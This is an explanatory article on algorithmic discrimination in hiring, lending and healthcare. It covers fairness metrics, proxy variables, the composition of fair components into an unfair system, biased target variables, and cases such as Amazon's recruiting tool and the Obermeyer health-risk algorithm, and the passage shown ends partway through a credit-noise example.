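# How AI systems built from fair parts can still discriminate

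## What counts as a fair part and a fair system

Algorithmic discrimination occurs when decisions made with the help of software treat people unequally or harm them unequally. It matters most when the decision is about something like a loan or a job, and when the inequality follows a protected characteristic, which is a trait such as race, sex, age or disability on which the law forbids discrimination. Computer scientists began to build a rigorous theory of the problem around 2011. Much of it concerns a single model that makes a single decision, but lenders and employers usually decide with a combination of models, cut-off scores, vendors' products and human reviewers.

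Suppose an employer has many applicants for the same job. A résumé screener, a program that reads applications and rejects some of them, makes the first cut. The remaining applicants take an online skills test. A model ranks those who pass, and a recruiter makes offers from the top of the list. Each of the three tools has a separate team, which has checked and approved it. Is the employer's hiring fair?

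A component is any part that shapes a decision, such as a dataset, a model, a score, a threshold, a vendor's tool or a human reviewer. The system is all the components that together produce the outcome a person receives, so this employer's system includes the recruiter as well as the software. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction between the model level, where researchers look for disparities in a model's outputs, and the system level, where those outputs interact with human decision-makers and an organisation's routines. It adds a society level for the cumulative effect of many such systems on who gets what.

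### Why people call a part ethical

The screener can be biased even if it never sees an applicant's race, sex or age, because other inputs, called proxy variables, can carry the same information. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, considers it naive to rely on leaving such characteristics out for this reason. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, study a scoring rule that has no access to a person's group, and note that it can still be biased between groups. The screener's team therefore still has to check the program's outputs after leaving a characteristic out.

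The skills-test team may have checked outputs and found that men and women pass at the same rate. That is better evidence, but equal totals can still hide bias. Ferrara describes a model that favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another, so the two biases cancel in the final figures while individuals still face different rules. Averages can also hide differences between subgroups. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) shows how a job advertiser could reach qualified women as often as qualified men and still rarely reach mothers.

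The ranking model's team defends it differently, arguing that it is accurate and that the people it ranks highly do turn out to be good at the job. But a model can be accurate on average and still make systematic errors about a minority. Ferrara gives the example of a credit model that maximises overall profit while denying loans to creditworthy minority applicants, because its training data reflect a history of redlining, the refusal to lend in minority neighbourhoods. Even an accurate ranking model predicts only its target variable, meaning a recorded outcome such as a supervisor's rating, which is not quite the same as good work.

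The remaining component is the recruiter, who makes the final decision. Having a person decide is not evidence that either the tools or the person is fair, though it is a familiar reassurance. Raman and colleagues point out that people in fields such as hiring and policing reinterpret a model's output, and that they vary in how sceptical they are of it and how free they are to depart from it. A recruiter might correct the ranking model's mistakes or add to them. Until someone compares the recruiter's decisions across groups, the recruiter is one more untested component.

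### Measures of fairness

Each of these defences relies on an idea of fairness that can be defined exactly. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a job, and an all-knowing observer can tell which of them could do it.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 25 |
| People selected | 50 | 35 |
| Qualified people selected | 40 | 20 |
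| Selection rate | 50% | 35% |
| Share of the qualified who get through | 80% | 80% |
| Share of those selected who are qualified | 80% | 57% |

Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, requires equal rates of favourable decisions across groups. It fails here because 50% of group A receives a favourable decision, compared with only 35% of group B.

The impact ratio expresses that comparison as a single number. Under the *Definitions* for automated hiring tools in the Rules of the City of New York, an auditor divides a group's selection rate by the highest selection rate of any group. For the table, this gives 35 divided by 50, or 0.70. For tools that score people without selecting anyone, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the sample's median.

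The usual benchmark for this ratio in the United States is the four-fifths rule, from the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's guidelines on employers' selection procedures (EEOC, 1978). Enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, and the employer in the table falls below that threshold. The guidelines apply the rule to race, sex and ethnic group, but not to age or disability. A smaller gap may still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer's conduct has discouraged one group from applying, while a larger gap may not count if the numbers are very small. For example, if five of ten applicants in one group and three of ten in another are selected, the ratio is 0.60, but selecting one more person from the second group would raise it to 0.80.

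Ferrara would replace fixed cut-offs of this kind with statistical tests that adapt to the size of the group. Fixed cut-offs raise false alarms about small groups, where the ratio can vary widely by chance, and miss real disparities in large ones. The rule's official standing has also weakened. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch, concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of employment law, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that a proposal to rescind them had gone to the White House for review.

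Equal opportunity, unlike demographic parity, takes account of who can do the job. It requires that qualified people receive favourable decisions at the same rate in every group. The decisions in the table meet this requirement, since 40 of 50 qualified people get through in group A and 20 of 25 in group B. However, the row above counts half of group A as qualified and only a quarter of group B. Someone who takes those figures at face value will think the employer has done well, but someone who suspects that the definition of "qualified" already favours group A will not. Equal opportunity is also hard to check in practice, because an employer seldom learns how the people it turned away would have done.

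Calibration within groups requires a score to mean the same thing in each group. If a model gives a set of people a 70% chance of success, about 70% of them should succeed, and this should hold in each group separately. If we treat "selected" in the table as a very crude score, it fails this test, because a selected person has an 80% chance of being qualified in group A and a 57% chance in group B. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that a decision-maker who knows that the same score means different things for two groups has an incentive to treat people with that score differently. The warning applies to most systems of several components, because a person or another component nearly always receives the score next.

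All of these measures compare averages. The employer could bring the table into demographic parity by adding 15 more people from group B without any regard to whether they can do the job, and the figures would look excellent. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, gave several examples in which demographic parity holds and the result for an individual is plainly unfair. They proposed individual fairness, which requires that people who are similar for the task at hand have similar chances of each outcome. In symbols:

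D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here x and y are two people. M(x) is the set of probabilities with which the procedure gives x each possible outcome, and D measures how far apart two such sets are. The distance d(x, y) measures how different the two people are for the purpose of this decision. When the outcome is a yes or no and D is the total variation distance, the condition requires that the gap between the two people's chances of a yes be no larger than d(x, y). If two applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 60% chance of an interview, the other's chance must lie between 50% and 70%.

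Somebody has to choose d, the measure of how similar two applicants are, and Dwork and colleagues concede that justifying access to such a metric is among the hardest parts of their framework. They expect it to be society's best current approximation, open to public argument and perhaps set by a regulator. A lottery that gives everyone the same chance meets the condition but is useless for choosing between applicants, so they propose looking for the most useful procedure among those that meet it. Individual fairness guarantees demographic parity only when the metric places the two groups close together. If the metric follows qualifications, and qualifications differ as they do in the table, an employer can be fair to every pair of individuals and still select the groups at different rates.

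### Standards that conflict

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can satisfy three group measures at once only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same base rate, meaning the same share of qualified people. The measures are calibration within groups, equal average scores for the qualified people in each group, and equal average scores for the unqualified. Dwork and Ilvento note that Alexandra Chouldechova independently found similar impossibility results. The theorem applies however the scores are assigned, even if people assign them, and aiming for approximate fairness does not avoid it.

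The table shows how sharp the conflict can be. Suppose the employer wants to fix calibration, so that in both groups 80% of those selected and 20% of those rejected are qualified. Group A already has these figures, but to match them in group B the employer could select only about eight of the 100 people. Fewer than three in ten of group B's qualified applicants would then be selected, compared with eight in ten of group A's.

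A public dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of rearrest, took this form. Critics showed that the tool wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants, and wrongly labelled white defendants as low-risk more often than Black defendants. Defenders replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the two sides were testing different conditions.

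Teams at a single employer can use different definitions of fairness without noticing. If the skills-test team aims for equal opportunity and the ranking team for calibration, each can honestly report that its component is fair, even though each component may fail the other team's criterion. The two reports then provide very little information about whether the hiring process is fair, even before considering how the tools interact.

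### Treatment and impact

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US statute on discrimination at work, covers two theories of discrimination, as the employment law firm Ogletree Deakins explains. Disparate treatment is intentional and occurs when an employer treats a person less favourably because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact occurs when a practice that is neutral on its face falls more harshly on a protected group. Such a practice can be unlawful without proof of intent, unless the employer can justify it. The impact ratio is a statistical method, not a third theory. In its June 2026 opinion, the Justice Department attacks disparate impact, but Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) advises employers that they can still face liability on that theory because the opinion lacks the force of law.

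Computer scientists have borrowed both phrases and use them more loosely. Ferrara uses disparate impact for unequal outcomes and disparate treatment for an unequal process, in which a model's internal logic depends on group membership either directly or through proxies. A process can be unequal in this sense without anyone intending it. The difference matters for the employer with three tools because, if all three teams acted in good faith, it may be hard to find anyone who meant to discriminate. The remaining question is how the tools and the recruiter together affect people.

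### From the parts to the whole

People naturally test one part at a time, and some law requires it. The *Bias Audit* section of the Rules of the City of New York bars an employer from using an automated hiring tool more than a year after its last audit. For a tool that selects candidates, the audit must include the tool's selection rates and impact ratios. An employer with several such tools could get a clean report for each one.

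Dwork and Ilvento call a component "fair in isolation" if it satisfies a definition of fairness when it operates alone. Their central claim is that testing components separately, without understanding the whole system, is "insufficient to safely draw either positive or negative conclusions" about the system's fairness. The theorems behind this claim concern, among other things, institutions that compete for or decide about the same people, but simple arithmetic makes the claim plausible.

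A system can be unfair even if each of its parts is fair. Suppose a résumé screener and a skills test, each tested on the full pool of applicants, both pass 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women. Each has a perfect impact ratio of 1. But if applicants must pass both to reach the ranking model, and the same men pass both while the women who pass the screener all fail the test, then 50 men reach the model and no women do. Such an extreme result is unlikely with real tools, but the two teams' figures would be the same in a harmless case, so nobody can work out the system's result from those figures alone.

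A system can also be fair when its parts are not. An employer might send one recruiter to a women's college and another to a men's college. Each recruiter alone fails any test of demographic parity between the sexes, but together they may bring in a balanced set of candidates. Dwork and Ilvento prove more generally that a designer can carefully combine components that seem unfair into a fair system.

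Testing the whole system still requires choosing which outcome to test. Dwork and Ilvento give the example of college admissions, where a place may be worth little to a student who cannot get enough financial aid to accept it. Similarly, equal rates of invitation to the employer's skills test would matter little if the job offers went overwhelmingly to one group.

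## Neutral inputs that stand in for race, sex or age

The obvious way to stop a model from discriminating by race is to delete race from its data. US lenders do this because federal law forbids them to price loans by race or sex, even where either would help predict default. The rule is easy to enforce. Gillis (2022) points out in *The Input Fallacy* that a company can document exactly which inputs its software received, whereas a loan officer who has met an applicant can hardly show that race played no part in the decision.

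Deleting the column for race, sex or age leaves most of its information in the other columns. In a segregated city, a postcode is a fair guide to race. A graduation year indicates a person's age, and a long career break suggests their sex. Each is a weak clue alone, but a model can combine hundreds of them.

### How a deleted variable comes back

Suppose a lender has the records of 2,000 past borrowers, half from group A and half from group B. One in ten borrowers in group A defaulted, compared with two in ten in group B, because families in group B have less wealth to fall back on in a bad month. The lender keeps no record of wealth. For simplicity, suppose also that within each group, default risk does not vary with postcode or income.

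| Postcode and income | Group A | Group B | Share from group B | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North, high income | 600 | 50 | 8% | 10.8% |
| North, low income | 200 | 150 | 43% | 14.3% |
| South, high income | 150 | 200 | 57% | 15.7% |
| South, low income | 50 | 600 | 92% | 19.2% |

If a model is given each person's group, it predicts a 10% risk for everyone in group A and a 20% risk for everyone in group B. It gives postcode and income no weight, because they don't improve the prediction once the group is known.

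Now the lender removes group membership from the data. The most accurate forecasts it can still make are the default rates in the last column, which vary with postcode and income because these indicate which group a borrower probably belongs to. Living in the South now adds 4.9 percentage points to the forecast, and a low income adds 3.5. Together they restore about 8.5 of the ten points that separated the groups before. If the lender approves anyone with a forecast below 15%, it approves everyone in the North and no one in the South. It therefore approves 800 people from group A and 200 from group B, an impact ratio of 0.25.

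The lender might decide that postcode is the cause and delete that too. Of the borrowers with high incomes, 12.5% defaulted, compared with 17.5% of those with low incomes. Income therefore takes over part of the weight that postcode had, and the weight on a low income grows from 3.5 points to 5. The lender now approves 750 people from group A and 250 from group B, which raises the ratio to 0.33, still far below four-fifths.

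This can happen without anyone at the lender intending it. Model fitting selects whatever weights reduce the model's errors, and if group membership predicts default, anything correlated with membership will reduce errors too. If the two groups had defaulted at the same rate, postcode and income would have received no weight in this example. The result therefore depends heavily on which outcome the lender records, because a badly chosen target variable can show a difference between groups where none exists.

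Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, formalize the extreme case, in which the protected characteristic z can be calculated exactly from the permitted inputs x, so that z = g(x) for some function g. Any rule f(x, z) that uses the characteristic can then be replaced by f(x, g(x)), which never receives z but makes identical decisions. They think the second rule should be at least as legally suspect as the first. They concede that exact recovery is unlikely in practice, but partial recovery is common.

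The lender's first model without group membership as an input underestimates group B's risk, even though group B gets far fewer loans. On average, it forecasts a default rate of 17.4% for group B, whose true rate is 20%, and 12.6% for group A, whose true rate is 10%.

### A lender in Southern Europe

*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) compared several models on 20,000 anonymised applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe, with a default rate of 15.2% over twelve months. A logistic regression, a simple model whose weights a person can inspect, had an impact ratio of 0.67 for a marginalised subgroup even though it received no sensitive attributes. Among creditworthy applicants, the subgroup's approval rate was 16.5 percentage points lower. A neural network, which can combine inputs in far more complex ways, had a ratio of 0.58.

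The neural network was also more accurate. Alcarva measures accuracy by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen applicant who defaulted as riskier than a randomly chosen one who repaid. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The logistic regression reached 0.734 and the neural network 0.792. A plausible reason for the neural network's wider gap is that a flexible model can exploit combinations of weak proxies that a logistic regression can only add together.

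Alcarva then tried to repair the models. One method, reweighing, changes how much each past record counts during training, so that group membership no longer predicts the outcome in the weighted data. In the worked example, the lender would give each defaulter from group B a weight of 0.75 and each defaulter from group A a weight of 1.5, with small adjustments for those who repaid. The weighted default rate would then be 15% in both groups and in every row of the table. The resulting model would treat the groups alike but would be useless, because it would give every applicant the same forecast.

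At the real lender, reweighing raised the impact ratio to 0.85 and lowered AUC by 0.011. Another method, adversarial debiasing, trains a second model to predict an applicant's group from the first model's output, and adjusts the first model until those predictions get worse. The adjusted model had an impact ratio of 0.84 and an AUC of 0.765, so it was both fairer by this measure and more accurate than the logistic regression the lender might have used for its simplicity.

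Some of the disparity in these ratios may reflect differences in the ability to repay, because Alcarva describes the disadvantaged subgroup as "ethno-socioeconomic", which mixes ethnicity with economic position. France's banking and insurance supervisor, the ACPR (2026), says more generally that a disparity is not necessarily discrimination, because calling it discrimination requires a judgement about norms and context. Even so, the Southern European figures show that leaving out the sensitive attributes came nowhere near equalising the results.

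### A student lender and a recruiting tool

Few companies publish the inputs to their models, so the best-documented cases come from regulators and reporters. Earnest Operations, a US student lender, used models to decide who could get a loan and on what terms. One model used the Cohort Default Rate, the average loan default rate associated with a particular college. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (July 2025) alleged in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* that this variable had a disparate impact on approvals and loan terms for one product, and that Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely than white applicants to be penalised.

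A college's default rate may well help a lender predict its graduates' earnings, but it describes how earlier students fared, not the applicant. Two applicants with the same income, debts and payment history could therefore get different terms because they went to different colleges. If Black and Hispanic applicants more often come from colleges with high default rates, they will more often get worse terms than other applicants with the same finances.

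Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million and to stop using the variable. It also dropped a rule that automatically rejected applicants based on immigration status. The state also alleged that Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact and had trained them on arbitrary human decisions. According to the ABA Banking Journal (2025), the state claimed that underwriters frequently bypassed the models and often favoured applicants because of assumptions about future income tied to their careers or education. If so, an applicant's college could have affected the outcome through the underwriter as well as through the model, and deleting the variable would have removed only the effect through the model. Earnest settled, so these allegations were never tested at trial.

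The best-known case in hiring is an experimental Amazon program that rated job candidates from one to five stars. Dastin (2018) described it in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, a Reuters report that relied on five people familiar with the project. Amazon had trained the program on ten years of CVs, most of them from men, according to Recruiter's (2018) summary of the story. According to the Reuters report, the program penalised CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and marked down graduates of two women's colleges. It favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which are more common on male engineers' CVs.

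Amazon edited the program to make it neutral towards the particular terms it had found. This has the same weakness as deleting postcode in the worked example, because a résumé contains thousands of other words. Privacy International records that Amazon gave up the tool by early 2017 because it could not be sure that the program would not find other ways to discriminate. Arab News (2018), which carried the Reuters story, also reports that the results were close to random.

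### Résumés and language models

Amazon could look up which words its program penalised, but a screener built on a large language model, the kind of system behind modern chatbots, takes in the whole text of a résumé and has no fixed list of inputs to edit. Employers therefore remove names and other personal details from the résumé itself.

In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works. They generated 100 anonymous résumés to match job advertisements in Singapore, then added a short section to each, listing languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men or women. They gave 18 language models the resulting 4,000 variants, with the work history and skills unchanged.

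The models identified ethnicity with an F1 score of at least 0.92 and sex with a score of at least 0.91, where F1 is a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. Tan and colleagues then varied how much of the added section they gave to one model, Gemini 3 Flash. Languages alone were enough for it to identify ethnicity, but it needed more information to identify sex. Its F1 score for sex was 0.47 with languages only, 0.77 when activities were added, 0.86 when volunteering was then added, and 0.98 when hobbies were added as well.

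They also asked the models to score each résumé for the job. They measured the share of jobs for which each group had a top-scoring résumé, and the best and worst groups differed by six or seven percentage points on average. Chinese men ranked highest most often, and Malay women ranked lowest. Men ranked above women in all four ethnic groups. Asking a model to explain itself before scoring did not reliably narrow the gap, which grew slightly on average.

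Tan and colleagues accept that a robotics club is relevant to some jobs, but they found that the groups ranked similarly in male-dominated, female-dominated and mixed occupations. When they varied only the stated language, for jobs that required no particular language, the Chinese-associated résumé won most often in all four models they tested.

Chen and Xiao (2026) point out in *Beyond the Name* that Tan and colleagues always removed languages last, so they never measured what the other details reveal about ethnicity when languages are absent. Chen and Xiao wrote 620 résumés for jobs in Sydney, all listing English as the only language, and tested nine models on them. Overall, the models identified the intended background 76% of the time. They were right every time when the cues were explicit, but with faint cues the rate ranged from 9% to 69% depending on the model. Deleting the languages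 field therefore does not reliably hide an applicant's ethnicity.

Chen and Xiao found, however, that when the models scored the same résumés for suitability, ethnic background changed the scores by less than 0.13 points out of 100, and most models shortlisted everybody. A model that can infer someone's background does not necessarily base its decisions on it. They also showed that a poorly designed test can create the appearance of bias. When they forced the models to choose between two equivalent candidates, the results showed an apparent impact ratio of 0.39 and a heavy preference for whichever résumé came first. When they allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared a tie at least 94% of the time.

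That flaw is less of a concern in the study by Tan and colleagues, which allowed ties and showed each pair in both orders. The disagreement probably has more to do with what each team counted. A single point can decide who scores highest, so a trivial difference in scores can visibly affect who leads the shortlist. This matters a great deal to applicants if the employer interviews only the top scorers, but hardly at all if it interviews everyone who scores above 70.

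Results also depend on the cues and the country. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) found that in German résumés written by language models, sex remained easy to recover after anonymisation and gender-neutral rewording, while ethnicity was hard to recover. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés with identical qualifications and asked five language models, each in two recruiter roles, to estimate a salary. The male versions got higher average estimates in all ten combinations, by 1% to 3%. In a smaller test with four of the models, replacing words like "empathetic" with words like "decisive" raised the estimate in all eight combinations, while using a male name, title and pronouns raised it in only four. Hiding names without changing the wording would therefore have left the more consistent cue in place.

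A résumé screener that passed its bias test last year may favour a different group after an update. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) changed only the name on otherwise identical résumés and found that racial bias reversed direction between generations of models.

### When a proxy carries real information

The lender in the worked example can reply that it would make more bad loans if it ignored region and income, because low-income people in the South defaulted almost twice as often as high-income people in the North. It would also be strange to forbid a lender to consider income, even though income differs by race and sex nearly everywhere.

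Gillis takes this objection furthest. She distinguishes inputs that accurately record the effects of injustice from inputs that are poor measurements. Women's incomes, for instance, may be lower because employers discriminate. Her example of poor measurement is the standard US credit score, which counts mortgage payments but not rent paid on time, although renting is more common among minorities. The remedy for poor measurement is to add an input. She cites a federal regulator's report on one lender whose model, which used non-traditional data, approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model would have, at average interest rates 16% lower.

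A rule against proxies might well have excluded the new data. It would also be very hard to write, because there is no clear line between a proxy and an ordinary input. Gillis argues that a model can recover race from combinations of inputs better than from a classic proxy such as a postcode. Restricting lenders to a list of approved inputs does not solve this, because the traditional inputs on the list are proxies too. It also makes predictions worse and leaves people whom the old inputs served badly no better off. Gillis calls this focus on inputs the "input fallacy" and argues that regulators should test a model's outputs instead.

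Ferrara proposes two tests that show how much a finding of discrimination depends on which inputs are considered legitimate. The first measures how much each input contributed to each decision, then trains a second model to guess the person's group from those contributions. If the guesses beat chance, the groups are getting unequal treatment. A lender that considers income could fail this test wherever incomes differ between groups. The second test checks whether group and ranking are still linked after controlling for task-relevant features. The same lender could pass this test if income counts as task-relevant. In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) take a similar approach to résumés. They split each disparity into a part that runs through job qualifications and a part that runs through demographic proxies, and found patterns of discrimination that are hidden in the overall gaps. In each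 case, someone must first decide which inputs count as qualifications, and that decision can't be made statistically.

Lipton and colleagues raise a separate problem with methods for repairing biased models. Many of these methods use the protected characteristic while training a model and withhold it when the model makes decisions. Such a model can help a group only by favouring people with traits typical of its members. In their invented hiring data, women average five years of experience and men eleven, and women tend to have longer hair. Past employers hired on experience alone. A standard repair almost equalised the hiring rates by rewarding long hair. Several short-haired women with more than twelve years of experience lost jobs they would otherwise have got, while some long-haired men with less experience benefited.

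A model can use other details as a stand-in for sex even when none is as obvious as hair length. Lipton and colleagues showed this with admissions data for about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme, to which they had added artificial bias against women. Correcting for the bias turned 43 admissions into rejections, and five of those 43 applicants were women whose other details resembled men's. Lipton and colleagues also proved that, for any given pair of group selection rates, no rule is more accurate than one that uses the protected characteristic openly and sets a separate cut-off for each group. However, such a rule looks very much like the disparate treatment that the law forbids.

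Leaving race and sex out of a lending model can hurt one protected group and help another. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, studied 79,251 personal loans from a US online platform whose model used neither. They reasoned that if a lender prices risk correctly, loans to every group should be about equally profitable. Loans to women returned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%, so women were paying too much for the risk they posed. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7%, while loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers returned between 8.3% and 8.8%, so Black borrowers were paying too little.

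Coots and colleagues could not see the platform's own risk score and had to estimate race and sex from names, but they had all the inputs. The model they rebuilt from those inputs overestimated women's risk and underestimated Black borrowers' risk, as the worked example does for groups A and B. Adding race and sex corrected both errors. It would also have raised approvals by 1.5 percentage points for women and cut them by 3 points for Black borrowers, whose average interest rate would have risen by 0.8 points. Fair lending law at the time did not permit a model that used race and sex.

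So the objection is right about women at this lender, who would have gained if the model had used their sex. Black borrowers, however, would have been worse off if it had used their race. Coots and colleagues suggest that one reason for the remaining difference in risk may be unequal access to informal help from family and friends. Whether people should pay more for a loan because their relatives have less to lend them is a moral question that a more accurate forecast does not settle.

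The objection about accuracy looks weak in the case of the Southern European lender. If the proxies had been essential, reweighing should have lowered AUC by much more than 1.1 points. But a small change in AUC can hide a large change for particular people. In the US audit, adding race and sex raised AUC only from 0.665 to 0.667, yet it would have changed who got loans and corrected a systematic error about two groups.

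Alcarva's ratios also don't show whether the repair helped the right applicants. Reweighing is one of the methods that Lipton and colleagues criticise, and the ratio could rise from 0.67 to 0.85 even if some members of the subgroup lost loans they would have had before. The lender could check this in its existing records by counting the members of the subgroup whom the old model would approve and the reweighed one would refuse.

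## Training records that misjudge some groups

The lender with 2,000 past borrowers had complete and correct records. It knew who had defaulted, and default was what it wanted to predict. Real records are often worse. An employer may have only managers' opinions of its staff and no direct measure of their work. A lender may know very little about applicants who have never had a mortgage or a second credit card. Neither has any record of how the people it turned away would have done.

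A learning algorithm can work exactly as its designers intended and still pass these faults on, because it learns only from the records. If the faults are worse for one group, the algorithm's decisions will be worse for that group too. The US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), which other federal agencies joined, lists unrepresentative data, historical bias and other errors together as possible sources of discrimination. Distinguishing them is useful because a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

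### Predicting the wrong outcome

Many US health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex illnesses. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to predict which patients will need the most care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the inputs, scores and patients' later medical records for one widely used software product at a large academic hospital. It compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

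The program did not use race as an input, but in effect a Black patient had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same help. Among patients at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. At the same score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

The fault lay in the target variable, the cost of a patient's care, which the manufacturer had chosen on the reasonable assumption that sicker people cost more to treat. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients' care cost on average $1,801 a year less than white patients' care. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poor transport, the demands of work and childcare, mistrust of the health system, and doctors' biases.

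The program predicted costs well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients had later costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. An auditor who also used cost as the outcome would therefore have found the program close to fair by the standard of calibration within groups. Auditors can't discover that a model's target is wrong if they test the model only against that target.

To measure the disparity, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients automatically put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%. No hospital could do this in practice, because it would need to know in advance how ill each patient would turn out to be. In a more realistic test, the researchers trained new models that differed only in what they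 were trained to predict.

| Target variable | Black share of the top 3% by predicted risk | Share of all costs found in that 3% | Share of all active chronic illnesses found in that 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of the patients selected. The hospital would have found fewer of its most expensive patients and more of its sickest ones. Doctors corrected very little of the original bias when choosing whom to enroll. Of the patients who actually enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Picking those with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%.

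The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found the same bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers to have the program predict a combination of health and cost, which reduced the difference by 84%, to 7,758. They hoped to include the improvement in a later version of the program.

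Other researchers have since used the case to test their ideas. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* presents a method called AEquity, which needed data from only 1,024 patients to identify the least biased of the three targets in the table. A hospital could therefore look for this fault without a national dataset, but only if it had recorded a better outcome to compare with cost. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* uses the same program to examine the choice of inputs. Extra inputs can do harm when the target is wrong. For example, people who live far from a hospital may cost less because they go less often. A model that takes distance into account would then predict cost better but illness worse.

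Hiring has a similar problem. Obermeyer and colleagues note that hiring models predict past employment decisions or supervisors' ratings, both of which can reflect bias by race and sex.

Suppose an employer has 100 staff from group A and 100 from group B, and 50 people in each group do good work. Managers give a good rating to 45 of the good workers in group A, 30 of those in group B, and nobody else. A model that predicted these ratings perfectly would pick exactly the people with good ratings. It would satisfy equal opportunity when measured against the ratings, because it would pick everyone with a good rating in both groups. But it would pick 90% of the people who actually do good work in group A and only 60% of those in group B.

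The impact ratio of 0.67 would alert the employer, because it is calculated without the ratings. But the employer might reply that group B performs worse, and its records would seem to prove it. The hospital could settle the question by counting illnesses, but an employer rarely has such an independent measure. Sales figures or error rates may depend less on a manager's opinion, but they are biased too if managers give their favourites the best customers.

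### Too little information about some people

A lender has one advantage over an employer, because loan repayment is close to what it wants to predict. But repayment can still reflect injustice. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, point out that employers who discriminate against a disabled person also make it harder for that person to repay a loan. Even a lender that accepts repayment as its target may have too little information to predict it equally well for everyone.

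A system may misjudge a group because its training data include too few members of that group. The most famous example is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial programs for guessing a person's sex from a photograph made far more mistakes about darker-skinned women than about lighter-skinned men. When software struggles to detect Black faces, Kusner and Loftus think its developers probably trained it mostly on white ones. The natural remedy is to train it on more photographs of the people it misjudges.

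In consumer credit, having data on few people from a group seems to matter much less than having little information about each person. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, used anonymised credit reports on 50 million US consumers to study how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicted default among mortgage applicants. Its AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for other applicants, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter than for everyone else. To include applicants whom mortgage lenders had refused, they checked whether people fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as credit cards and car loans.

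They then trained their own models on about 365,000 mortgage applicants, 23% of them from minorities. Giving both groups equal weight in training should have narrowed the gap if it came from having too few minority applicants, but it made virtually no difference. Neither did training a separate model for each group. AUC also barely changed when Coots and colleagues added race and sex to their lending model. Adding a person's group to a model can raise or lower the forecasts for the whole group, but it doesn't show which members will repay.

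About half of the accuracy gap came from differences in what the credit files contained. The score had an AUC of 0.72 for people with one or two accounts, compared with 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Minority consumers were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts. A serious past default also made the score less accurate, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have one. Laura Blattner told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that a single default several years ago "may not tell much about the future".

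The rest of the gap is harder to explain, and most of it concerns people with no past default. Blattner and Nelson considered whether they had missed payments to payday lenders, which often do not report to the main credit bureaus, but adding payday-loan records did not help. Another possibility is that minority and low-income borrowers have less stable incomes, which would make a first default harder to predict from any credit file.

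A noisier score can reduce a group's approvals even if its members are just as likely to repay. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and 800 in each group would repay it. People in group A have long credit files, and those in group B have short ones. The lender approves anyone whose forecast chance of repaying is at least 85%.

| Forecast chance of repaying | Applicants from group A | Applicants from group B |
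|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 0 |
| 90% | 0 | 300 |
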